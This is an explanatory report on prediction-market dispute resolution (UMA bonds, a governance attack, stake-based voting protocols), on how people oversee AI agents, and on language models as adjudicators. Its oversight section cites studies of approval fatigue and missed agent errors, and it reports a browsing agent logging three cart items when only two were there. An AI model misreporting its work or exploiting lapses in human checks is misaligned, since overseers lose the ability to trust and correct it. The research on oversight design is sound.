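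A count of votes overstates how many markets the voters decided, because nearly every dispute seems to lead to a vote, including the first disputes whose results the market ignores. Liu and colleagues' 3,323 votes date from before June 2026, and March alone had 354. Three more months at that pace would bring the total to about 4,400, close to the 4,334 disputes that Jia and colleagues counted by September.

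None of these rates measures errors, because a wrong proposal that nobody challenges counts as a smooth settlement. The rates also give a small bet on a tennis match the same weight as the $345 million set of bets on peace with Iran, so the share of money in dispute could be much higher than 0.2%. A low rate may mean that proposals are accurate or that losers don't object, depending partly on how much it costs to object.

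### When a challenge is worth the bond

Suppose a challenger risks a bond *B*, gains a reward *G* if successful, and believes the proposal is wrong with probability *p*. On average, the challenge pays if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*B* > 0, or *p* > *B*/(*B* + *G*).

A challenger who risks a $750 bond to win $375 must be more than two-thirds sure of being right to expect a profit (750/1,125). A proposer risks $750 for a $2 reward, so proposing is profitable only for someone who is right more than 99.7% of the time, which was the accuracy of the first approved proposers. At 85.8%, a proposer would lose an average of about $105 per attempt if every mistake cost the bond. People who proposed at that accuracy presumably didn't understand the odds, or held winning contracts and wanted their money quickly.

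A trader with money in the market has more to gain from a challenge. If a successful challenge also saves a position worth *L*, the threshold falls to *B*/(*B* + *G* + *L*).

| Value of the trader's position | Certainty needed with a $750 bond | With a $75 bond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% |
| $50 | 64% | 46% |
| $375 | 50% | 15% |
| $2,000 | 24% | 4% |
| $20,000 | 4% | 0.4% |

A trader with $50 at stake who is 60% sure that the proposal is wrong would lose an average of $45 by challenging it with a $750 bond, so the trader does better to accept a result that is probably false. If 200 traders are in the same position, together they stand to lose $10,000, and as a group they should challenge even if they are only 7% sure. But the system accepts only one challenge per proposal, so one person has to risk the bond, and each of the 200 would rather it were someone else. That person may need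 $1,500 to challenge twice, because the second round can produce the same wrong proposal. A holder with $20,000 at stake has an incentive to dispute nearly everything. The same bond can therefore leave errors uncorrected in small markets and encourage weak challenges by large holders.

Small traders don't need to act on an obvious error if somebody else is looking for errors to earn the $375 reward. Checkers earn less on average as fewer proposals are wrong. If 0.3% of proposals are wrong, checking one earns $1.13 on average, and less if several people compete for the same reward. Liu and colleagues estimate that a human check costs about $1 for five minutes and $4 for twenty, so careful human checking hardly pays. They estimate that a quick AI-assisted check costs about $0.20, which leaves a profit if the AI can spot the errors.

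Cutting both bonds to $75, with the reward still at half, would help the trader with $50 at stake. The same challenge would now gain an average of $22.50. But a lower bond has three costs:

- False proposals become a better gamble. A proposer who would make $10,000 from a wrong result needs a 7% chance that nobody objects with a $750 bond, and only 0.7% with a $75 one. The approved list limits who can try this.
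- Delay becomes cheap. Two challenges force a vote, so holding up a market would cost $150 instead of $1,500. At 5% interest, a five-day delay costs the winners of a $1 million market about $685.
- Proposers can afford to be careless. With a $2 reward, the accuracy they need to break even drops from 99.7% to 97.4%.

Lowering only the challenger's bond avoids the first and third of these. But if a challenger risks $100 to win the same $375, a challenge pays for anyone who is 21% sure of winning, and voters would face many weak cases. Letting traders pool a bond seems like a better fix. Each of the 200 traders would put in $3.75, which is enough to discourage a frivolous objection from a group with little at stake, but not enough to stop people from defending $50.

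The example market needs much smaller bonds. A buyer who must post a $50 bond to reclaim $300 for a broken camera should complain if they are more than 14% sure of winning. A $750 bond would raise that threshold to 71% and leave most buyers with no practical remedy.

### When the vote itself goes wrong

Challenges are useful only if the vote that follows is sound. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trading asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. According to Liu and colleagues, public evidence showed that no qualifying agreement existed. Somebody proposed "Yes" anyway, and somebody else challenged it, as the design intends, but UMA's voters made "Yes" final. The Block reported that Polymarket called it an "unprecedented" governance attack by a large holder of UMA tokens.

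UMA fines voters in the minority, so those who rejected "Yes" would have lost tokens. No higher body could review the vote. A fall in the token's price would have hurt honest and dishonest holders alike. Liu and colleagues point out that such a loss is unrelated to what an attacker gains from a particular market and does not compensate the traders who were cheated.

Their alternative is to make voters risk enough to cover the damage. Let π be the most that anyone could gain from a false result, and α the share of the vote needed to control it. The stake behind the vote must then be at least

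π/α.

If a false result could bring in $2 million and half the votes decide, the market needs a total stake of $4 million. Whoever controls the vote then has at least $2 million staked, and losing that stake afterwards would cancel the gain. With UMA's 65% threshold, a total stake of about $3.1 million would be enough.

The condition is harder to meet when the same money backs several markets, because a voter can lose it only once. Liu's protocol therefore assigns each voter a share of every market's requirement, in proportion to the stake they commit there, and no voter's total may exceed what they own. If a voter with $5 million were the only backer of two of these markets, each requiring $4 million, their total would be $8 million, so the protocol would admit one market and postpone the other. If a second voter with $3 million joined and both committed all their money to both markets,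 their totals would be $5 million and $3 million, exactly what they own, so the protocol could admit both markets.

The rule is stricter than it needs to be in this case. A lone voter who falsified both markets would gain $4 million and could lose at least as much. With a third market of the same size, the voter would gain $6 million but lose at most $5 million, so cheating would be profitable. Liu and colleagues prove that their rule makes every attack unprofitable, whichever voters collude, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

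### Paying voters to take part

Stake protects a market only if its owners turn up, and checking evidence takes effort. Liu's protocol adds a reward and a review:

1. For each challenged market, the protocol estimates the possible gain from the open interest, the total value of positions that are still live. It then announces a reward.
2. Voters decide how much stake to commit. If they commit too little, the market waits.
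3. The vote settles the market and traders receive their money at once, but the winning voters' stake stays locked.
4. While it is locked, anyone can post a bond and escalate the result to a more trusted reviewer. If the reviewer finds that the vote was wrong, the voters behind it lose their stake, which goes towards compensating the traders.

Voters share a fixed reward in proportion to their stake, so it takes a smaller total reward to attract one large holder than many small ones. Suppose a market needs $1 million of stake and a check costs each voter $1. One voter with $1.5 million will take part for a reward of $1. Ten voters with $100,000 each would need a total reward of $10, because each gets only a tenth. The protocol looks for the smallest reward that brings in enough stake, so one or a few large holders often decide the market. This concentration does no harm as long as the reviewer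 reliably punishes false votes, but there may be no other voters to correct a large holder.

Liu and colleagues estimated the rewards using 3,029 Polymarket markets that traders had challenged before June 2026 and the stakes that UMA's voters held at the time. They assumed a 65% threshold and, for each market, drew each voter's checking cost at random 1,000 times, around an average of $0.20, $1 or $4.

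| Average cost of a check | Reward sufficient for 99% of admitted markets | Reward sufficient for 99% of voting rounds |
|---|---|---|
| $0.20 | About $20 | About $200 |
| $1 | About $120 | About $1,000 |
| $4 | About $480 | About $4,000 |

The middle column shows results as if each market were the only one. The last column uses a more cautious method and groups the markets into the 401 rounds in which they actually came up, most of which contained several markets. The median round cost far less, about $13 at $1 a check.

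Liu and colleagues note that one forfeited $750 bond would cover the reward in 99% of markets, even when checks are expensive. But UMA gives half of a losing proposer's bond to the challenger, and the remaining $375 would cover the $120 reward but not the $480 one.

The term "admitted" also excludes the most dangerous markets. In 24 markets, a little under 1% of the sample, the required stake was more than all of UMA's voters had together. Attacking those markets could have been profitable even if a reviewer had taken the attackers' entire stake. The protocol would send these markets straight to the reviewer, so the most valuable markets might never reach a vote.

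Capacity has also shrunk as the dollar value of staked UMA has fallen. A single market with $5 million of open interest needs about $7.7 million of staked UMA to be secure, because 65% of the stake must be worth at least $5 million. On some of the dates that Liu and colleagues examined, the total stake was worth less than $7.7 million. Only staked tokens can vote, although UMA says that an attacker would have to acquire 65% of *all* UMA tokens. An outsider who bought and staked new tokens would need about 1.9 times the existing stake, since the purchase also enlarges the total. On those dates, that would have cost less than about $14 million before any rise in the price.

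### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that each market has a clear correct answer and that every voter who takes part does the work of checking the evidence and learns the truth. It does not cover voters who collect the reward without reading the evidence.

Open interest is a natural estimate of the possible gain, but it can grow after the protocol has measured it. Trading usually continues during a dispute. Jia and colleagues found 2,347 markets with trades in the 24 hours after what they call the risk point, which is normally the first dispute. The median wait for the first of those trades was an hour. An attacker could secure a vote backed by enough stake for the market's current size, then buy more of the losing side. The estimate would also leave out bets on other platforms. An operator could stop new bets once a dispute begins, or require more stake than the formula gives.

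Liu and colleagues assume that someone escalates every manipulated result in time and that the reviewer always identifies the false votes. Of their assumptions, these two seem the hardest to satisfy. Escalation requires a bond, so traders with little at stake face the same poor odds as before, although a share of the attackers' stake could fund a generous reward for escalating. Their reference setting locks the stake for 48 hours, and they leave the right length to future work. A longer lock gives people more time to object but keeps the stake from backing other markets. An operator who has found a reviewer that everyone trusts has already solved the problem of choosing an adjudicator, so the vote mainly saves that reviewer's time.

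Even a successful review would not reverse the payout. In the Ukraine market, holders of "Yes", including any attacker who had bought the contract cheaply, would have kept their winnings. Holders of "No" would have had to wait for compensation from the stake of the voters who backed "Yes", and would have received none unless someone had posted the appeal bond before the lock ended.

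## Choosing between human approval and supervision, and making supervision work

UMA's challenge window relies on a stranger noticing a bad proposal within two hours and putting up $750. An operator that wants more reliable checking can pay people to approve each decision before it takes effect, or to supervise software that decides by itself and step in when something looks wrong. Approval can protect participants less than supervision, because people who approve hundreds of routine decisions tend to stop reading them.

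### Four questions about each kind of decision

One market makes many kinds of decision, and they don't all need the same treatment. For each kind, the operator should ask four questions.

1. Can a wrong decision be undone? If the operator can reverse it cheaply, supervision is usually enough. If not, a person should approve it first, or the operator should add a delay during which it can still be reversed, as escrow does for payments.
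2. How fast does it take effect? A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, understand it and act. If the decision takes effect sooner than that, the operator has to slow it down, require approval or set limits in advance.
3. How many are there? The number of decisions multiplied by the time a careful check takes gives the hours needed. If the staff don't have those hours, they will fall behind or approve without reading.
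4. Does the person see independent evidence, such as the messages and photographs in a dispute, or only the software's summary?

In the example market, the answers might look like this.

| Decision | Can it be undone? | Number a day | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing $300 for a camera | Yes, the market can refund the buyer itself | About 10,000 | Supervision, with disputed payments held |
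| Releasing $20,000 for a watch | No, the market cannot afford the refund | 5 | Approval |
| Closing a seller's account for good | Partly, but lost sales do not come back | 3 | Approval, after a short automatic suspension |
| Blocking a suspicious message | Yes, but often too late to help | 2,000 | Software decides, and staff review samples |

The fourth question is the easiest to overlook. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study participant was using a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

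A meeting in Singapore in May 2026 led to a published version of the procedure. AI companies, government institutes, academics and civil society groups from 13 countries contributed to ten principles for managing AI agents. The tenth, on human oversight, calls for human decisions at defined points, because nobody can approve every action of an agent that works through long chains of steps. These points are chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action. Between them, operators can use live monitoring, batch reviews or AI-assisted oversight, and they can relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A separate principle requires independent evidence from monitoring that does not rely on the agent's own reports.

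Zhu and Cai (2026) reach a similar position in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents. They would let an agent do more only where evidence supports it, including evidence that people can detect failures and recover from them. They also warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

### Staffing and errors in the example market

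Suppose software decides whether to release the money in each of the market's 10,000 daily deals. The operator could have reviewers approve every release, or it could let most releases go through and have supervisors examine only the 150 deals flagged because they end in a dispute. A quick approval takes two minutes, while a proper review of a flagged case, including the messages and photographs, takes ten.

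| | Approve all 10,000 | Examine 150 flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work a day | 333 | 25 |
| People needed, at eight hours each | 42 | 4 |
| Employees needed to cover seven days, at 40 hours a week | 59 | 5 |

Four people can examine 150 cases in a day, but not always within an hour of each ruling. Even if disputes arrived evenly around the clock, there would be 6.25 an hour, and a single supervisor on the night shift, who can finish six, would slowly fall behind. An evening rush would be worse. If flagged payments went out automatically after an hour, some would go out before anyone had looked at them. The operator should therefore hold them until a supervisor has ruled. This puts the supervisor in the loop for those 150 deals and lets the other 9,850 proceed without waiting.

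Now suppose that 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. If flags catch 70 of them and supervisors correct 80% of those, supervisors correct 56 and 44 stand. Of those 44, 30 never reached a supervisor and 14 did. With *W* wrong decisions, a share *f* of them flagged and a share *s* of the flagged ones corrected, the number left is

*W*(1 − *fs*).

Even perfect supervisors would miss the 30 errors that are never flagged. Raising the supervisors' rate from 80% to 90% would cut the remaining errors from 44 to 37, and raising the flagging rate from 70% to 80% instead would cut them to 36. But catching more errors usually means flagging more sound decisions too. If flagged cases doubled to 300, reviewing them would take 50 hours a day and seven people.

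Supervisors also introduce errors. Of the 150 flagged decisions, 80 were right, and if supervisors wrongly overturned 10% of those, they would add 8 errors, bringing the total to 52. Approvers can introduce many more because they review every decision. If they rejected just 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, they would create 99 new errors, about as many as the software made.

Without counting these new errors, approvers would have to catch more than 56 of the 100 wrong decisions to do better than the supervisors. They would have two minutes for each case, and 99 out of 100 decisions would be correct.

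### Why supervisors miss errors

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As a system takes over more of the work, its operators get less practice and know less about what it is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it fails. An employee who settled 30 camera disputes a day would learn to recognize a faked photograph, but may have forgotten how after two years of watching software settle them. The disputes that still need a human are likely to be the hard ones.

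*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who oversee AI agents and connects it to three other problems.

- Loss of situation awareness means that the supervisor no longer perceives and understands the current state of the system. Someone who steps in at step 40 of an agent's work first has to reconstruct the other 39.
- Automation bias and the related effect of anchoring both favour the machine's answer. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with it if they see it before forming their own.
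- Approval fatigue sets in when people have answered so many prompts that they stop paying attention to what they approve.

A break may cure fatigue, but it will not restore a lost skill or show the supervisor what happened in the first 39 steps.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch an agent's errors when nothing draws attention to them. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the automated checks, and a comment pointed out the error. In the remaining two, it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

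Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden errors, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a supervisor's confidence is a poor guide to whether a case needs a second look. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the error, so the gap does not prove that slower checking works better. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors and advanced programmers 57%, but people who often used AI agents did no better or worse than those who rarely did.

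The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. Many review screens add this kind of extra work by letting reviewers approve with one click but making them fill in a form to object.

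Another large experiment comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users to approve each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would replace most of those prompts. To support the change, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

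The testers caught 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The comparison may overstate the software's advantage. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a command had deleted a database. The post also does not report how often the automated check blocked safe commands, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, so even developers who caught three times as many would miss most of them.

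The results also show that a tired approver adds little to a good automated check. The testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the check blocked, or 15%, but only 6 of the 116 that it missed, or 5%. The testers and the check tended to miss the same commands. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone.

These catch rates can replace the assumptions in the staffing example, though checking code is different from settling a dispute about a camera. At 39%, approvers would leave 61 of the 100 wrong decisions in place, and at 13.6% they would leave 86. Both are worse than the 44 left under supervision, but that figure assumes supervisors catch 80% of the flagged errors. If they too caught only 39%, they would correct 27 of the 70 flagged errors, leaving 73 of the 100 wrong decisions in place. Approval at 39% would then catch more errors than supervision,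 but it would need about ten times as many staff.

Supervision therefore does better only if supervisors are more accurate on each case than approvers would be. It helps that they get five times as long and know from the flag that something may be wrong. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants readily spotted the errors that came with a visible failure. An operator that gives its supervisors neither the time nor the evidence shouldn't expect the 80%.

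### How people supervise coding agents

The best field data also come from Anthropic. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, on about 9% of turns (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

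Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. With experience, users move from being in the loop to being on it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interpreted the same figures more cautiously, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Interruptions nearly doubled, but even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run to the end.

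The figures don't show whether experienced users catch more errors. They may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Turns may also last longer when the agent doesn't stop for approval, which gives users more time to interrupt. Many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

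By August, users were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which suggested that many were clicking through by reflex. The approval rate alone can't prove this, because if 99% of the commands were safe, users who approved 97% of them would be slightly too strict. A better clue is that the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work. People do push back when they get a few substantial decisions instead of hundreds of small ones, although they may reject a plan because they dislike it, not because it is dangerous.

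Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic gains if customers leave its agent running for longer. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

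In the February study, only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's general programming interface appeared to be irreversible. If the same were true of the market's 10,000 decisions, 80 would need approval. At ten minutes each, they would take about 13 hours a day, which two people could handle properly. But the estimate relied on Claude to judge which actions were irreversible, and an irreversible action that it misjudged would go ahead without approval.

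### Does oversight wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who hand work to an agent get less practice at weighing evidence and questioning answers, skills they need to oversee it. As their attention weakens, they approve more readily. If developers then treat approvals as a sign of success and train the agent on them, it may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that people check even less carefully.

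They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise its actions while a plan is under way. They add that agents are improving faster than people's habits can adjust. They also respond to the argument that better explanations will solve the problem, saying that a tired reader won't study an explanation and that a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust.

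The fall in catch rates within a session fits the claim about fatigue, but evidence for lasting harm to oversight is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on workers' own reports and on research into other uses of AI, such as essay writing. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, heavy users did no worse than others, which suggests that agents don't quickly erode people's ability to check them. With only 36 participants, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Nobody seems to have tested the training loop on a deployed agent.

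The opposing view is that people can oversee agents well if they do so selectively. Anthropic argues that people need to be in a position to intervene when it matters, and that a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, supports selective review with a simulation. It used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose and software that scored the risk of each. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, who caught every dangerous action until reaching a capacity of *C* cases and then began to tire. The reviewer's reliability at case number *n* was

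max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)].

With a capacity of 25, for example, the reviewer is 60% reliable by the 45th case and 20% reliable from the 65th onward.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
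| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing everything was worse in all three cases, because safe actions used up attention that the dangerous ones needed. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that reviewers tire and is not a finding about real people. The best shares don't apply to the example market, because 83 of Turan's 125 actions were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking, while only 1% of the market's decisions are wrong. The market should therefore send people a far smaller share of its decisions.

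The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want to save human attention for decisions that need it, and their proposals include letting an agent finish a batch of work before a person reviews it. They and Anthropic disagree about what supervisors need between interventions. Anthropic emphasises good visibility and a simple way to step in. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because someone who rarely does the work may no longer recognise a bad result.

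Selective supervision could make this worse, since supervisors see only unusual cases and lose their sense of what is normal. Settling the question would take a trial that followed both kinds of overseer for months and tested their skills at the end. Constant approval fails within hours, so until then an operator should probably supervise selectively and use some of the time saved to keep its supervisors in practice.

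### Remedies and the evidence for them

Mitchell and colleagues list many possible remedies but do not estimate how well each one works. One is to plant known errors among the real cases and count how many the supervisors catch, which measures the catch rate that the staffing example assumed. If each of the market's four supervisors got two planted cases a day, the four would spend a combined 80 minutes a day on them, and each would have seen 40 after 20 working days. For a supervisor who caught 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell a good supervisor from one who has stopped reading the cases, but not to rank four good ones.

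Planted cases must not affect real participants, so the market should use copies of old disputes with no money attached. The operator should also decide who sees the scores. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge performance.

Planted errors may do less to keep people alert. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, but if the effect is real, a reminder wears off within one task. Telling people how they did may work better. Participants saw their results halfway through the study, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of this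 improvement came from practice.

A known catch rate also helps an operator decide when to relax supervision, as the Singapore principle allows. If a perfect checker finds no errors in 300 randomly chosen decisions, the operator can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If the checker catches only half of all errors, the operator can be equally confident only that the rate is below 2%. The result applies only to the version tested, so the operator should restart the count after a major update.

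There is little direct evidence that rotating people between tasks helps. Testers' catch rate dropped after 50 prompts, which suggests moving people to other work before then. But approving a command may take a few seconds, so 50 prompts are not equivalent to 50 camera disputes. The market's supervisors each handle only about 38 cases a day, so rotation would mainly preserve their skills. Each could settle a few disputes a day from the original evidence, without seeing the software's ruling.

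A supervisor can also judge each case before seeing the machine's answer, which should prevent anchoring. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The rate of switching to a wrong answer on the system's advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

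Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) behaved similarly. They gave in to a wrong suggestion about 7% of the time, and they were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not it was right. These rates don't show how much judging first helped, which would require a comparison with people who saw the advice straight away. The results do suggest that people who have committed to an answer tend to defend it. Judging first is probably still worthwhile for the market's flagged cases, where the software is wrong almost half the time. It would make little sense for the rest, where the software is nearly always right and a stubborn reviewer would mostly add errors.

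Improving the supervisor's screen has produced mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, with 12 people each, on how to present an agent's work. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. It helped participants find errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is a reason to show supervisors evidence about the result and not just an account of the steps.

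In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The errors typically entered less than a fifth of the way through the run. Showing a supervisor the contradiction when it first appears might therefore help more than a summary at the end, though Wang and colleagues did not test this with people.

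The longest of these studies, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), examined whether the job was bearable. It followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 statistics students used. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, and they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything.

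In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors and send messages to students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions to reflect that feedback. The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page, which gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their work made a difference, probably because the assistant's behaviour had changed only once. The study did not measure how many errors the tutors caught, so it can't show whether being happier with the work made them better supervisors.

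The tutors also had no agreed standard to apply. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and show people where they disagree, but someone with authority has to set the standard. The example market would have the same trouble if one supervisor refunded buyers for a scratched camera and another did not. Until the operator decides which supervisor is right, it cannot know whether there were 100 wrong decisions or how many of them its supervisors have corrected.

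## Using an AI model as the adjudicator

If one of the example market's supervisors refunds buyers for a scratched camera and another does not, the operator could give every dispute to one AI model with one set of instructions. This would also be cheap. A UMA bot answers prediction-market questions for about half a cent each, according to Kota's 2026 Yale thesis, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*. At that price, the market's 150 daily disputes would cost about 75 cents a day, though disputes with many photographs would cost more.

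An AI adjudicator typically works like this:

1. The operator puts together a file containing the rule, each side's statement and the evidence. For a public event, a search engine may supply news reports.
2. A language model, which is software trained to read and write text, receives the file with instructions on what to decide and which rulings it may give.
3. The model returns a ruling, its reasons and a confidence level, often a number between 0 and 1.
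4. A program checks the confidence level, and any other warning signs, against limits that the operator has set. It then either carries out the ruling or passes the case to a person.

Under Baum and Laux's test, that person is a gate for the cases they receive. For the rest, humans are out of the loop unless someone can still halt the payment. The confidence level is the model's own estimate, so the operator has to check against known outcomes whether rulings marked "0.9" are right nine times in ten.

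### Agreement with UMA's voters

The language models that Wen and colleagues tested did better at deciding disputes than at predicting them. Five models were asked to apply the rules of 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had reached a final result, using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreed with UMA's final ruling | Same answer in all three runs |
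|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 88% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, search version | 71.43% | 86% |

Only four markets separate the top three models, so their order means little. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer more consistently across repeated runs than the ordinary version, but agreed with UMA less often. A model can therefore make the same mistake every time, which matters to an operator who wants consistent rulings in disputes over scratched cameras.

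Agreement with UMA is also different from accuracy, because UMA's voters can be wrong. A model that ruled "Yes" on the Ukraine minerals deal would have matched the official result but been factually wrong. DeepSeek disagreed with the voters on 27 of the 259 markets. If the voters got 26 markets wrong, the same agreement rate could mean that DeepSeek was right on 258 markets (nearly 100%), if all 26 mistakes were among those 27, or on only 206 (80%), if the voters were right every time it disagreed.

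Wen and colleagues suggest that models able to match UMA's rulings could reduce bias and manipulation in the process. But a model that matched every ruling would reproduce the manipulated ones too. The market's price may also have helped the models. Trading continues during a vote, so information from before the decision can include the price, which often shows which side traders expect the voters to choose. If, say, 75% of these markets had ended in "No", a program that always answered "No" would have been more accurate than the search version of GPT-4o.

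A panel whose members hold no bets could settle the matter by deciding the 27 disputed cases again, without knowing which answer came from UMA. At $1,500 a case, the price for domain-name disputes, this would cost about $40,000. The panel would also need to review a sample of the other 232 cases, where the model and the voters agreed but could have made the same mistake.

### Three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions

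Kota tested GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,189 Kalshi questions that had closed since May 2025, although the results tables list GPT-4o in place of GPT-5 Nano. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market resolved, and every model received the same sources. Each model answered "Yes" or "No" and gave its confidence and reasons.

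Kalshi's own settlements served as the correct answers. These are also one adjudicator's rulings, but Kalshi's staff check named sources, and the questions were not selected for being disputed.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Always answering "No" | 59.0% |
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| GPT alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority of the three | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
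| Vote after debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote answered 12 more questions correctly than DeepSeek alone. Kota calls this improvement statistically significant, but the published tests compare the voting methods with each other and with debate, not with DeepSeek.

Three votes should have helped much more. If each model is right 82% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority is right with probability

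3 × 0.82² × 0.18 + 0.82³ = 0.91.

The majority actually scored 83%, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was wrong 77% of the time, about four times its usual rate. The earlier calculations for panels of colluding referees apply here too, even if the models don't collude. Models trained on similar text and given the same ten sources may misread those sources in the same way.

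One question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The correct answer was "Yes". The sources put the House bill's cuts at about $625 billion and said the Senate's version would add more than $200 billion. All three models noticed these figures but answered "No" because no source said that a bill had been signed.

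In other cases the evidence was missing. The models had to decide whether the S&P 500 share index had passed a certain level during 2025, but the search returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and all three models answered "No". A simple price feed would have supplied the figure, but better reasoning would not have. Overall, the weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of company questions.

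In the first round of the debate, each model answered alone. In the second, it read the other two models' reasons and could change its answer. Kota blames the poor result on confident models that were wrong but argued well enough to win over models that were right. This happened to GPT, which switched from a right answer to a wrong one 26 times and from wrong to right only 16 times. Earlier research found that debate helped in arithmetic, where a model can check another's steps. Checking is harder when the question is how to read an ambiguous news report.

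But persuasion cannot explain most of the drop. The three models changed only 88 answers between them, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Undoing every change would still leave each model at 75% or 76%, compared with 81% or 82% in the test without debate. The scores were therefore already lower before any model read another's argument, possibly because the debate used different instructions. The experiment shows that this debate did little good, but it is weak evidence that debate does harm.

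All the models in these two tests were small or have since been superseded, and nobody seems to have published a rerun with the much stronger models of late 2026. A newer model might well get the Medicaid question right, and one that ran its own searches might find the missing share prices. It is harder to guess whether the mistakes of several newer models would overlap less. An operator should measure that overlap on its own cases before paying for three models instead of one.

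### Which cases to pass to a person

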